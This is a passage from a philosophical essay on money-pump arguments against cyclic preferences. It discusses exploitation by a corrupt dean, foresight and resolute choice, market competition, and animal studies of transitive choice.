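Suppose Mr. S. chooses contract A from all three, and the department head then tells him the associate professorship has been withdrawn. If he still has his preferences between pairs, he will now ask to be an assistant professor instead. He has changed his mind because he lost a job he wasn't going to take, and unlike Maurice, he can't point to any change in the other two jobs. Signing a different contract wouldn't have avoided this. If he had signed B, he would switch to A if C was withdrawn, and if he had signed C, he would switch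 to B if A was withdrawn.

Levy mentions that we could also keep acyclicity from being empty by requiring people to be indifferent between options that differ only in what the person turned down. He sets this requirement aside to keep the discussion simple. Gustafsson's treatment of the lecturer's case relies on a similar rule. If such a rule covers C chosen over A and C chosen over B, there seems to be no good reason to exclude C chosen over both.

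### The return of two old objections

Levy concludes that the single-choice argument faces the same two objections as the pump. The first is that exploiters are too rare to matter. Similarly, Levy thinks a cycle will only rarely leave someone without a satisfactory choice, because cases like Maurice's are very common and so preferences between pairs often imply nothing about a choice among three. The second is that people can avoid exploitation while keeping their supposedly irrational preferences. Levy says Mr. S. can likewise choose a job at random, or take the wider set of options into account, and still have cyclic preferences.

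The point about rarity has little force against someone who thinks, as Gustafsson does in his book, that one possible situation can show that a set of preferences is irrational. But Levy's better point doesn't depend on how common the cases are. If two people could have the same three preferences between pairs, and only one of them would be dissatisfied whichever contract they signed, the cycle alone can't explain that person's dissatisfaction.

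Drawing lots would spare Mr. S. from standing at the desk all day, but it wouldn't necessarily give him a satisfactory choice. If he draws the full professorship and still prefers the assistant professorship, he has ended up with one job while preferring another that was available, just as if he had chosen deliberately. The choice is satisfactory only if his preferences between pairs don't apply when all three jobs are available, so this objection depends on the same disputed claim.

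### Preferences that apply only to pairs

Suppose Mr. S. accepts that claim about himself and says his preferences were only meant for choosing between two jobs. Whether this is a good defence depends on what the preferences are about. If a balance shows that an apple outweighs a pear, the pear outweighs a plum, and the plum outweighs the apple, the balance is broken, even if its owner never needs to compare more than two pieces of fruit. Each piece has its own weight, whatever is in the other pan. But three football teams can beat one another in a circle without anyone having made a mistake, because each result is about a match between two teams. The league just needs another way to pick a champion.

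Mr. S.'s preferences are more like the readings on the balance. He cares about rank and salary, and a post's rank and salary don't depend on what else is on offer. The coffee drinker with the sweet tooth can make a better case. The drinker's rule is to go by taste where there is a difference and otherwise to take less sugar. This rule doesn't settle a choice among three cups, because the cup with two lumps tastes the same as both of the others. The drinker could adopt a separate rule for three cups without contradicting the first one. Even so, it would be odd to change cups just because someone had removed a cup the drinker didn't want.

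Cyclic preferences can also give some guidance when there are more options. If the department head added an assistant professorship at $4,000, Mr. S. would presumably like it less than any of the other three jobs, so he could rule it out. He would lack guidance only in choosing among those three.

People can also use something other than preferences to choose. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, discusses a defence of cyclic preferences by Andreou that relies on this. The defence centres on Warren Quinn's example of a man attached to a device that causes him pain. He gets money for each higher setting, and he always prefers the next setting up to the one he is on. But he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, where he is rich and in agony. Whichever setting he chose permanently, he would prefer another. Yet he can see that some settings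 are good and others terrible, and it would be sensible to choose a good one.

Thoma thinks that preferences among options can misrepresent what a person cares about. In a difficult choice, people usually consider particular features first, such as rank and pay, and form an overall preference only near the end, so they can make mistakes on the way. If Mr. S. can settle on one of the three jobs by thinking about what matters to him, he should check whether the same considerations support all three of his pairwise preferences. If they don't, at least one of those preferences is mistaken. If they do, his preferences may accurately reflect concerns that don't single out any of the jobs.

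Limiting Mr. S.'s preferences to pairs doesn't protect him from the dean, who only ever offers him a choice between two contracts. If he decides about each swap as it comes, he will still go round the cycle and lose $60. That is awkward for Gustafsson's suggestion that the single choice among all three jobs reveals what is wrong with the money pump's victim. Someone whose preferences apply only to pairs would have no trouble with that choice but would lose the money anyway, so his loss must have another explanation, perhaps only that he decides about one pair at a time.

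## The trader who sees the scheme and refuses

A third candidate has the same preferences among the three posts as the first two candidates, but she knows her corrupt dean's whole scheme before it starts. She holds the full professorship (A). He will offer to swap it for the assistant professorship (C), then C for the associate professorship (B), and then B for A-minus, the full professorship less $20. Only the last swap costs her money. She refuses and keeps her $20, and she still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

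A trader who sees the scheme could avoid exploitation in several ways. Some protect her only against this series of offers, and others require her to turn down something she prefers.

### Stopping in time

She could stop trading once she sees what is happening. Frederic Schick suggested this in 1986, and Rabinowicz quotes his remark that the victim "need not act as if he wore blinders." That is surely right, but it doesn't tell her when to stop. If she stops after one swap, she has C, which she prefers to A, her original contract. If she stops after two, she has kept her money but holds B, which she ranks below A.

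A trader who follows a rule of never paying for a swap gets the same result. She accepts the two free swaps, which leave her with B. She then refuses the third because of her rule, even though she ranks A-minus above B.

The trader could also keep track of what she has already held and refuse to buy back a worse version of it. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that Gustafsson's argument wrongly leaves no room for this precaution. The objection concerns Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. The trader can remember that she once had A for nothing, but if the principle is true, that memory gives her no reason to refuse A-minus when her only alternative is B.

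Against this dean, the memory rule also leaves her with B. To end up with something she prefers to A, she has to think about the offers still to come.

### Looking ahead

Suppose she uses backward induction. She starts with the last offer and works back:

1. At the third offer, she would have to choose between A-minus and B. She prefers A-minus, so she would accept.
2. At the second offer, taking B would therefore lead to A-minus. She prefers C to A-minus, so she would refuse and keep C.
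3. At the first offer, taking C would therefore mean keeping C. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.

She makes one free swap and stops at C. She still prefers B to C, but she knows she wouldn't keep B.

Rabinowicz shows that longer versions of this scheme also fail if refusing a swap ends the offers. A trader who accepts the first swap has correctly predicted where it will lead, and she accepts only because she prefers that result to what she already has. So she can't end up with anything she ranks below her starting point.

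### When looking ahead makes her pay

A more persistent dean can still exploit a candidate who foresees the scheme. In the series of offers Rabinowicz found in 1997, the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, and makes three offers in all. The candidate knows that she would accept the last offer, whatever it was, since it would bring her something she prefers and nothing would follow. The same reasoning applies to the second offer. So if she refused the first, she would make two swaps instead of three. Two swaps lead to B and three lead to A-minus, and she prefers A-minus to B, so she accepts all three offers.

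This reasoning relies on a prediction about what she would do after refusing the first offer. But according to backward induction, a rational person wouldn't refuse it. If she did, she would have some reason to doubt that her later choices would be rational. And if she expected to make certain mistakes later, refusing the first offer could be the right choice.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the difficulty with a scheme called the upfront pump, in which accepting any offer ends the series. The candidate again holds A. The dean first offers to take $20 from her and go away, which would leave her with A-minus. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A. If she refuses that too, he will make a final offer of C for A.

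| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | What she expects if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C | Accept |
| First: A-minus for A | A-minus | B | Accept |

So she pays the dean $20 at once for A, the contract she already holds. She knows what she is doing. If she doesn't pay, she can't count on keeping A, because she would trade it for C at the last offer. She can't count on getting C either, because she would take B first. And she would rather lose $20 than end up with B.

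Gustafsson and Rabinowicz defend this result without assuming that she would trust herself after an irrational choice. They assume only that she stays rational, and goes on trusting herself to be, as long as her choices so far have been rational. Their argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that it is rational to refuse the first offer. She would then reach the second offer still trusting herself.
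2. Suppose that it is also rational to refuse the second offer. She would then expect to take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing isn't rational after all, and she would take B.
3. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. But she prefers A-minus to B, so refusing the first offer isn't rational either, which contradicts the supposition.

A trader who never looked ahead would do well in the upfront pump. She would refuse A-minus because she prefers A, refuse B for the same reason, and finally swap A for C at no charge. An exploiter therefore has to know how the victim makes decisions, since the original scheme takes money from traders who don't look ahead and the upfront pump from those who do. The scheme with repeated offers works on both kinds of trader, but it needs the more doubtful assumption about backward induction.

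Gustafsson's million-dollar scheme is a longer version of the upfront pump. Suppose that a very rich candidate would always pay one cent more for the contract she prefers than for the alternative, however much both cost. The dean first asks for $1,000,000.02 to let her keep A. If she refuses, he will offer B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. He has to be ready to make about a hundred million offers, but he makes only the first, because she accepts it.

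The weaker assumption about future rationality is also useful against people without cyclic preferences. Elga and Gustafsson's *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026) relies on it in an argument about people who dislike betting on matters where their evidence is unclear. Such a person might prefer a bet on a fair coin landing heads to a bet that there is extraterrestrial life, and also prefer a bet on tails to a bet that there is no such life. Suppose she is about to learn whether the coin matches the facts about life, where heads matches life and tails matches no life. Elga and Gustafsson prove that for at least one of the two pairs of bets, she would stop preferring the coin bet whichever answer she got. They argue that anyone with such a predictable reversal is open to a money pump.

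They conclude only that if it is irrational to be vulnerable to a money pump, it is irrational to care whether one's evidence is clear. Someone who finds it reasonable to prefer betting on the coin could therefore deny that being vulnerable to a money pump is irrational.

To explain why he still doubts that exploitability proves irrationality, Rabinowicz compares the candidate with someone who expects her judgment to get worse. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her tonight. She now thinks a certain claim would be 75 per cent likely to be true even if that happened, but the brainwashing would leave her only 50 per cent confident of it. Today a bookie sells her two bets. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if she is brainwashed. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if she is not brainwashed. If she is brainwashed, he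 will buy the second bet back tomorrow for $10, which she will then think is fair.

She loses $1 either way. Without the brainwashing, she loses the first bet and gets a refund on the ticket. With it, she makes $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the ticket.

Refusing today's bets wouldn't help her if the bookie were persistent. Tomorrow he could offer her $10 for a promise to pay $20 if the claim is true, and after the brainwashing she would accept. If he adds a small bonus to each bet, backward induction leads her to take them all today. Yet it is reasonable to expect brainwashing to spoil one's judgment. Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the candidate with cyclic preferences doesn't expect her judgment to get worse. He still thinks it shows that a person's being exploitable despite her foresight isn't enough to prove her irrational.

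### Sticking to a plan

The candidate could defeat the upfront pump by deciding to keep A and then refusing all three offers. But planning alone isn't enough. In the original scheme, she might decide that B is acceptable and accept two swaps to get it. When the dean then offers her A-minus, A is no longer available and she prefers A-minus to B, so she abandons her plan and pays. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, because she plans without considering whether she will keep to the plan.

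Edward McClennen defended a firmer policy called resolute choice. As Rabinowicz explains it, a resolute person looks at all the results she could reach, picks one she considers worth choosing, and carries out every step towards it. In the upfront pump, the candidate could aim for any of the three contracts, and each would require her to go against her preferences exactly once. She has to refuse A-minus to end up with B, refuse B to end up with C, and refuse C to end up with A.

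McClennen explains that the trader can refuse because adopting a plan changes her evaluations. Someone who plans to make two swaps and refuse the third may start out preferring A-minus to B. By the time the third offer arrives, her commitment to the plan has led her to judge B the better choice.

The policy works only if she can find a result to aim for. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can still pick something worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if she can't. A resolute person with a vicious cycle has no plan to stick to, much as Mr. S. had no satisfactory choice when all three contracts were available. McClennen assumes that this never happens.

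Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. In one version, the trader can't depart from her plan once she adopts it. He finds this implausible, since she could still say yes to the dean. He also argues that the power to bind herself would be an extra option that the original scheme doesn't include. Even if the dean allowed it, he could charge so much that she wouldn't use it. Rabinowicz rejects a similar objection to resolute choice in general, because a resolute person "is not a robot" and makes a new decision at every step. That seems right if she can still change her mind, but it doesn't defend the version in which adopting the plan removes that choice.

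In another version, she cares about keeping to her plans, so she would rather stick to the plan and have A than break it and have C. Gustafsson replies that this is irrational, because she adopted the plan to avoid paying for nothing and the last offer doesn't require her to pay. He says the same about wanting not to be pumped. He regards the lost chance to keep A for free as a sunk cost, and paying to get A back need not be irrational.

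This is a strict view of what people may care about. Many people value keeping a resolution even after the original reason for it has gone, and it isn't obvious that they are irrational. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is departing from a purely formal decision theory, which wouldn't restrict preferences in this way. But he needs some such limit, because otherwise people could eliminate any cycle by redescribing the options.

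She could try to avoid choices that might end badly, instead of binding herself to one plan. *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) discusses this policy, known as self-regulation. In Gustafsson's account, a self-regulating person asks what she would be willing to pick if she could choose directly among A, A-minus, B and C. She wouldn't pick A-minus, so where possible she avoids any option from which rational choices could lead to it. In the upfront pump, she therefore refuses to pay the $20.

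Gustafsson mainly objects that the proof by contradiction still applies to this trader. If she refuses the first offer, she can expect to end up with B, which she likes less than A-minus. He also describes a money pump with chance events in which accepting and refusing both lead to gambles she wouldn't have picked directly. Since she can't avoid such a gamble, self-regulation doesn't tell her to refuse, and she pays.

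### What refusing costs

Not every offer comes from an exploiter, so a policy of refusing can mean missing good trades. The rule against ever paying for a swap is the most expensive. Suppose a colleague will exchange offices for $20, and the candidate thinks the better office is worth $200 to her. Following the rule costs her $180, which is three times what the first candidate lost to the dean. If every paid offer came either from a colleague like this or from a dean who would take $60, it would be worth refusing them all only if more than three-quarters came from deans. (All these figures except the $60 are invented.)

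The memory rule, which forbids buying back anything she once held, takes less work but can also go wrong. If she swaps A for C and the university then cuts the assistant professor's salary to $4,000, it would be sensible to pay $20 to get A back, but the rule would stop her. She could apply the rule only to swaps within her cycle, but then she has to know which options form the cycle, and finding out may take a lot of checking.

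Backward induction has a less obvious drawback. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes a series of offers in which looking ahead leads a person with cyclic preferences to defeat her own ends. Let A-plus be the full professorship with a $20 bonus, and suppose the candidate still prefers C to A-plus. The dean offers her B for A, then C for B, then A-plus for C, and any refusal ends the series. At the last offer she would keep C. Knowing this, she would refuse the second offer, because she prefers B to C. And since she prefers A to B, she refuses the first offer and keeps A. If she had accepted all three swaps, she would have had the same post and $20 more.

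Someone who ranked all the contracts from best to worst and looked ahead in the same way would always get the best one the series could lead to. Someone who ranked A-plus highest, for instance, would make all three swaps and collect the bonus.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't count missing a benefit as exploitation, and the example of the woman with the endless offers shows why Gustafsson doesn't treat it as a sign of irrationality either. But on the pragmatic reading, it is hard to see why losing $20 to a dean should count against a person's preferences if missing a $20 bonus doesn't.

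### Whether escaping clears her

If cyclic preferences are irrational because of the losses they cause, they don't seem irrational in a trader who never loses anything. That conclusion is reasonable if the concern is with likely losses. She may even do better to keep her preferences and take easy precautions than to spend hours revising them.

The trader's escape proves less if a merely possible loss is enough to show that her preferences are irrational, as it is on Gustafsson's principle that there is no rational luck. To answer him, she needs a rational way of deciding that works against every possible exploiter. Backward induction fails against the upfront pump. Resolute choice would work if her cycle is benign, so her defence depends largely on whether resolute choice is rationally permissible.

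Rabinowicz thinks resoluteness is a kind of self-control, which is desirable but not a requirement of rationality. McClennen seems to want rationality to require it, but a defender of cyclic preferences needs only the weaker claim that rationality allows it. If the candidate may rationally stick to her plan, her preferences don't force her to pay. If she lacks the self-control to stick to it, the plan was never available to her, so she doesn't break the rule against knowingly paying for what one could have kept. Gustafsson therefore needs a case in which she can follow the plan but would be irrational to do so. He stipulates that every plan is available to her, and argues that following this one would be irrational because she would choose against her own preference.

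That argument doesn't apply if she changes her preferences, as McClennen suggests. But Gustafsson thinks that if people have to change their preferences to escape exploitation, the original ones still seem irrational, and so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." A tyrant could fine people for any preference, so having to give one up under threat doesn't always discredit it. But the dean gets his $20 only because she agrees to pay it. If she can avoid agreeing only by no longer preferring C to A, she hasn't shown that someone can hold all three preferences without being exploited.

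A candidate who keeps all three preferences but declines to act on one of them is harder to judge. Her preference for C over A already takes account of everything she cares about, so she can't defend refusing C by comparing herself to a dieter who wants cake but doesn't eat it. The dieter prefers on balance not to eat the cake, because he wants to lose weight more. According to Gustafsson, refusing C at the last offer is irrational, so she has avoided one irrational act by committing another.

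The trader could answer that refusing C is part of a plan that gets her A, and that without the plan she would have ended up with A-minus. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan. But by the last offer she can no longer end up with A-minus, and her only alternative to A is C, which she prefers to A.

I think this objection is convincing on the symptomatic reading and much less so on the pragmatic one. If preferences are there to guide people towards what they want, it seems perverse to criticize her for ignoring one when doing so lets her keep both the professorship and the $20. On the pragmatic reading we can defend her conduct, but her preference for C over A is harder to defend, since she does better in the upfront pump by ignoring it.

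On the symptomatic reading, avoiding the loss doesn't make cyclic preferences rational, just as refusing to bet doesn't make a racegoer's inconsistent odds consistent. This assumes that the person who avoids the loss still has those preferences. If preferring C to A means being disposed to choose C over A, someone who always refuses C when she holds A no longer has that preference, so her preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson instead takes a preference to be a disposition to rank the options in a certain way when comparing them. On his view, she can refuse C every time and still have cyclic preferences.

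One could also blame the way she makes decisions. Bales (2017), in the Monash University thesis *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues that this should be the default response to the money pump, and that a particularly plausible attempt to undermine it fails. The candidate's case gives this some support, because with the same three preferences she pays in the original scheme if she is short-sighted, in the upfront pump if she looks ahead, and in neither if she is resolute.

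But one can also keep the method fixed and change the preferences. Someone who ranked the contracts from best to worst wouldn't pay in either scheme, whether she was short-sighted or far-sighted. If she was short-sighted, she would move only to contracts she liked better, and if she was far-sighted, she would end up with the best on offer. The candidate pays because of her preferences and her method together, so the fact that she could avoid paying by changing her method doesn't show that her preferences were blameless.

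## Markets and animals: whether losses remove cycles

A candidate who sees through the dean's scheme can keep both her money and her cyclic preferences. But if most people are less alert, exploitation might still make such preferences rare. According to the selection argument, exploitable agents lose resources and so die out, leave fewer copies or are redesigned, until most of the remaining agents have transitive preferences. This argument requires actual exploiters, because agents lose resources only if someone really exploits them, whereas Gustafsson's argument about rationality requires only a possible exploiter.

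Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, distinguishes two versions of the argument in economics. In the first, self-impoverishing trades bankrupt people with unusual preferences, so these people play no important part in the economy. In the second, self-impoverishing trades are uncommon, so the preferences that lead to them must be too. The forum members who looked for real money pumps found no clear case, which is some evidence for the second version's premise. But pumps would also be uncommon if many people had cyclic preferences and hardly anyone exploited them.

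### What selection needs

Losses will remove cycles only if several conditions hold:

1. Situations that turn the cycle into a loss come up in practice.
2. The losses are large enough to matter beside everything else that makes agents richer or poorer.
3. They affect how long agents survive or how many successors they have.
4. Getting rid of the cycle costs less than keeping it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the first two. Suppose that people pass on their preferences, and that someone who is one per cent poorer has one per cent fewer successors. A $60 loss to the dean is 1.2 per cent of a $5,000 salary. If everyone with cyclic preferences met a corrupt dean once a year, their numbers relative to everyone else's would halve in about 57 generations. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting him each year, this would take about 58,000.

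People with cyclic preferences may not lose money even when they are offered trades that could exploit them. A participant in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who asks why we never hear of people being money-pumped. Beckstead finds it more plausible that people don't act on their preferences as inflexibly as the argument assumes than that nobody offers them the right trades. If so, a person could have cyclic preferences all their life and stop trading whenever the losses started to become large.

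The third condition often fails for people, since a professor who loses $60 will probably have as many children as before. It's more likely to hold for a bird that loses a tenth of its food. The fourth may fail because the rule that produces a cycle may be useful in other ways. The coffee drinker's rule, for instance, works well for any two cups, and a replacement that never produced a cycle might do worse in most cafés.

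### One trader and a consumer who changes her mind

Laibson's example of a market pump concerns present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. A consumer has three units of goods for the first day, two for the second and one for the third. Her satisfaction on each day is the logarithm of what she consumes, so an extra unit adds less the more she already has. On any day, she gives satisfaction on later days half the weight she gives to satisfaction that day.

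On day one she therefore cares equally about days two and three. On day two she will care about day three only half as much, but she doesn't foresee this. A trader can exploit her in two steps:

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

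With only one trader, the consumer accepts the first offer because, by her day-one standards, it is just as good as what she has. She gives up some goods for an even split between the second and third days. On day two she again wants more for that day, and gives up more goods to get it. She finishes with less on every day than she had at the start, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit out of six. Laibson adds that the trader couldn't profit from a consumer who foresaw her change of mind.

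Her rankings on day one and day two are each transitive, and they form a cycle only when combined. Her preferences therefore aren't cyclic in the way Mr. S.'s are, and in this respect she is more like the nobleman who expects to become right-wing. Most economic work on markets and money pumps concerns people like her, so it bears only indirectly on someone who holds all three preferences at once.

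### Whether competition protects her

When traders compete, they have to offer better prices. In Laibson's example, the consumer can then swap a unit on one day for a unit on any other day. She evens out the last two days, changes her mind, and swaps back to exactly what she had at the start, so she completes the cycle without losing anything.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. Their consumers trade in a competitive equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand, and may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour. No consumer in such an equilibrium makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, because competition removes the profit that a monopolist could make from her. Laibson and Yariv conclude that the absence of money pumps doesn't by itself distinguish people with standard preferences from people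 without them.

This counts against both versions of the selection argument. The market doesn't bankrupt the inconsistent consumer, so it doesn't remove her. And an economist who looked for victims of money pumps and found none couldn't infer that everyone's preferences were consistent.

According to Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, the theorem applies only if consumers know present and future prices and have preferences that are separable over time. Separable preferences mean that the satisfaction consumers get from one day's consumption doesn't depend on what they consume on other days.

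Selden and Wei describe an example from Laibson and Yariv that breaks the second condition. On day one, a consumer cares only about how much she will have on day three. On day two, her utility is ln(*c*₁ + α*c*₂ + *c*₃) + *c*₂, where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are her consumption on the three days and α lies between 0 and 1. To see how she could lose, let α be one half and suppose that units for different days trade one for one. If she reaches day two with one unit, she will consume it all that day. If she reaches day two with half a unit, she will save it all for day three. So on day one, she does best by giving half of her only unit away. (These figures show why she would want to. The prices in an actual equilibrium could be different.)

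Trading costs also weaken the protection. Someone who swaps and then swaps back, as Laibson's consumer does in the competitive market, pays any broker's fee twice and ends up slightly poorer. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that when trading is costly, only people who mispredict their own future behaviour would plausibly make a money-losing series of trades. A consumer who knew she would swap back wouldn't pay for the first trade.

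A market can make a consumer worse off without reducing her wealth. Laibson gives another consumer the same preferences but 2.5 units for the first day, 2 for the second and 1.5 for the third. At competitive prices, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units in all, so nobody has taken anything from her, but by her own standards on each of the three days, she would have been better off not trading. Selection that works through wealth wouldn't remove her, however unhappy she was with the result.

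Even that kind of harm may fade when people can sign long contracts. In a model of contracts with present-biased consumers, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) find that consumption is smooth in every period except the last. The last period counts for less as the contract gets longer, so the welfare loss from present bias eventually vanishes.

### Rival exploiters

Gustafsson discusses a similar suggestion by Etchart, who argues that if anyone can enter the business of exploiting people, competition among exploiters will bring the price down. Gustafsson replies that each exploiter would make less profit but the victims would still lose their money. (He gives a similarly short answer to Etchart's thought that inconsistent people wouldn't do to others what they wouldn't like done to themselves. Some exploiters are consistent, and some don't live by the golden rule.)

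Who is right depends on whether the rivals compete on price. If several deans could each offer Mr. S. all three contracts, he could buy every swap from whichever dean charged least, and the fee would fall from $20 towards the cost of the paperwork. If the deans took turns without competing on price, he would still pay $60 per cycle, divided among them.

Undercutting may not protect him either. If the paperwork costs $1 a swap, a lap of three swaps costs him $3, and twenty laps cost him $60, as much as one lap with a dean who has no rivals. Cheap offers might come more often, and his preferences give him no reason to stop after the first lap.

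Competition weakens the upfront pump, in which the candidate pays the dean $20 to make no further offers. He can't stop rival deans from making similar offers, so she has less reason to pay him if she expects one of them to do so.

Laibson's slides also describe a market that bears out Gustafsson's reply, using a model by Gabaix and Laibson. Some customers choose a bank by its headline price and don't foresee its extra fees, while others know about the fees and take the trouble to avoid them. Suppose that an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, that half the customers pay $90 a year in fees they didn't foresee, and that avoiding the fees takes $10 worth of effort. (I have chosen the numbers to illustrate the model.) Competition drives the headline price down to $55, at which the banks break even:

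| Customer | Headline price | Fees or effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the fees | $55 | $90 | $145 |
| Avoids the fees | $55 | $10 | $65 |
| Uses a bank with no extra fees | $100 | $0 | $100 |

No bank makes a profit, yet customers who don't foresee the fees pay $45 more than the honest bank would charge. The honest bank can't win them over by explaining this, because once they understand the fees, they do better to stay with their current bank and avoid the fees. Laibson calls this the "curse of education", because customers who learn about the fees become unprofitable but don't move to the bank that taught them.

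These customers misjudge a price and need not have cyclic preferences. But their case shows that exploitation can last in a competitive market when the victims don't see what they are paying. A good money pump may last for the same reason. The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* points out that being money-pumped must feel like a series of gratifying transactions. A victim who is pleased with every swap has little reason to look for someone who charges less.

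### Buyers who copy one another

In Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Money Pumps in the Market* (2008), the exploited people have a faulty way of deciding what to buy. Each considers buying a lottery, observes one person who has already bought it, and buys it if that person's experience was good.

Suppose that a ticket costs $3 and pays $10 one time in four. On average it returns $2.50, so it's a bad buy. But a quarter of the people who check with an earlier buyer will meet a winner, and they will all buy a ticket. (Again the numbers are only an illustration.)

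Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people over time through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. For example, someone might buy the asset and sell it at a higher price, and a person who happens to see them profit might buy it next. No single trader has to know anyone's preferences or make a series of offers, as the dean does.

This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv's theorem, because their consumers know the prices they will face, while these buyers judge the asset by how one person happened to fare with it. So competition protects people from some of their inconsistencies but not from every kind of bad reasoning. Neither model gives a reason to expect markets to have removed cyclic preferences. If competition protects people who have them, those people suffer no losses that could drive them out of the market. If it doesn't, some traders depend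 on them for income.

### A bird that does best by choosing in a circle

Selection against cycles should be easier to find among animals, because food matters more directly to an animal's survival than $60 does to a professor's. But selection can also favour cycles. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston's *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate may choose intransitively, because an option may soon disappear or a better one may soon reappear. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) illustrates the pattern with someone who prefers apples to oranges and cherries to apples, but chooses oranges over cherries.

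An invented example shows how such a circle can pay. A bird sometimes finds two prey animals together. It can eat only one at a time, and the other may get away while it does:

| Prey | Food value | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it gets away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Grub | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Snail | 20 | 6 | 3 |

If the bird finds a moth and a grub, it should take the moth. The grub will still be there four minutes later, but the moth will be gone by the time the bird has eaten the grub. If it finds a grub and a snail, it should take the grub for the same reason. But if it finds a snail and a moth, it will lose whichever it leaves, so it should take the snail, which is worth more.

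| Prey found together | Take first | Food gained | Food gained by taking the other first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth and grub | Moth | 20 | 10 |
| Grub and snail | Grub | 30 | 20 |
| Snail and moth | Snail | 20 | 10 |

The best policy is therefore to choose the moth over the grub, the grub over the snail and the snail over the moth. If the three pairs are equally common and the bird searches for 20 minutes between finds, a bird that follows this policy gains 52.5 units of food an hour. A bird that ranked the prey and always took the higher-ranked one would gain at most 47.4 units, about a tenth less, so natural selection would favour the cyclic policy.

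The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a press release about the 2014 paper, gives a human example. A small property developer renovates one house at a time, and some houses take longer than others. The developer might prefer house B to house A if only those two were for sale, but house A might be the best choice when a third house is also for sale.

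The bird's choices are cyclic, but its preferences among complete outcomes may still be transitive. When it chooses the moth over the grub, it is choosing a moth followed by a grub over a grub alone. It could want only to get as much food as possible for the time it spends, which is a transitive preference. The forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* interprets the 2014 result similarly. On this interpretation, the presence or absence of an option gives the animal information about its surroundings, which changes what it wants at that moment.

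A bird might instead follow a fixed rule for each pair of foods, wherever it is. An experimenter could then swap its moth for a snail, the snail for a grub, and the grub for a moth with a wing missing. The bird's choices would be truly cyclic, and it would lose food as a result. But if nobody in the forest offers such trades, the bird doesn't lose food this way there, so selection doesn't act against the rule because of it.

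### How often animals choose in circles

Studies of animal choice usually offer two options at a time and check whether the choices among any three options form a cycle. Three options make three pairs, and the choices between them can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. An animal that chose at random would therefore look transitive three-quarters of the time, so researchers have to test whether its choices are transitive more often than that.

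*Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* (2013) tested 40 female fish, offering each one three males, two at a time, and counted the male she spent more time beside as the one she preferred. If the females had chosen at random, about 30 would have had transitive preferences, but 36 did. The other four were no less decisive, so their cyclic preferences don't seem to come from a lack of interest in the males.

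Arbuthnott and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, used a larger set of options. They counted how many groups of three mates formed a transitive order, then shuffled the direction of the choices 100,000 times to see how often random choices would produce at least as many. According to a later paper on worms, male flies that chose between females from ten inbred strains ranked all ten transitively. Ten strains form 120 groups of three, and random choices would make about 30 of them cyclic.

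The later paper, *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), also lists primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds among the organisms that have shown transitive choice. The worms it tested chose among foods as if maximizing a single measure of value, even when both the quantity and quality of the food varied.

The same species can also choose in a circle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) describes worms that preferred one odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The circle was robust, although the researchers had to adjust the doses to find it. Circles in group choices often arise because members rank the options differently, even if no member's own ranking is circular. If a third of the worms ranked the odours A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds would choose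 A over B, two-thirds B over C and two-thirds C over A. The researchers report that such differences did not cause the circle they found.

A study of monkeys hints that the stakes matter. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017), a monkey called Ada chose between pairs of foods when she was full, somewhat hungry and very hungry. Her choices contained several cycles when she was full, and hunger made the monkeys' choices more consistent. A full monkey loses little by taking the worse food, so this fits the idea that inconsistency survives where it does little harm. But Ada faced each pair only twice in each condition, and a full monkey may just be less attentive.

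If natural selection removed cyclic preferences, we would expect transitive choice in many species, as we find. But this is weak evidence that selection removed them, because simple rules often produce transitive choices anyway. A female fish that always chose the larger of two males would never choose in a cycle, even if none of her ancestors had lost anything through cyclic choices. To show that losses removed the cycles, researchers would have to compare related animals with and without cyclic preferences and find that those with them left fewer offspring as a result.

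### Cycles of preference and changes of state

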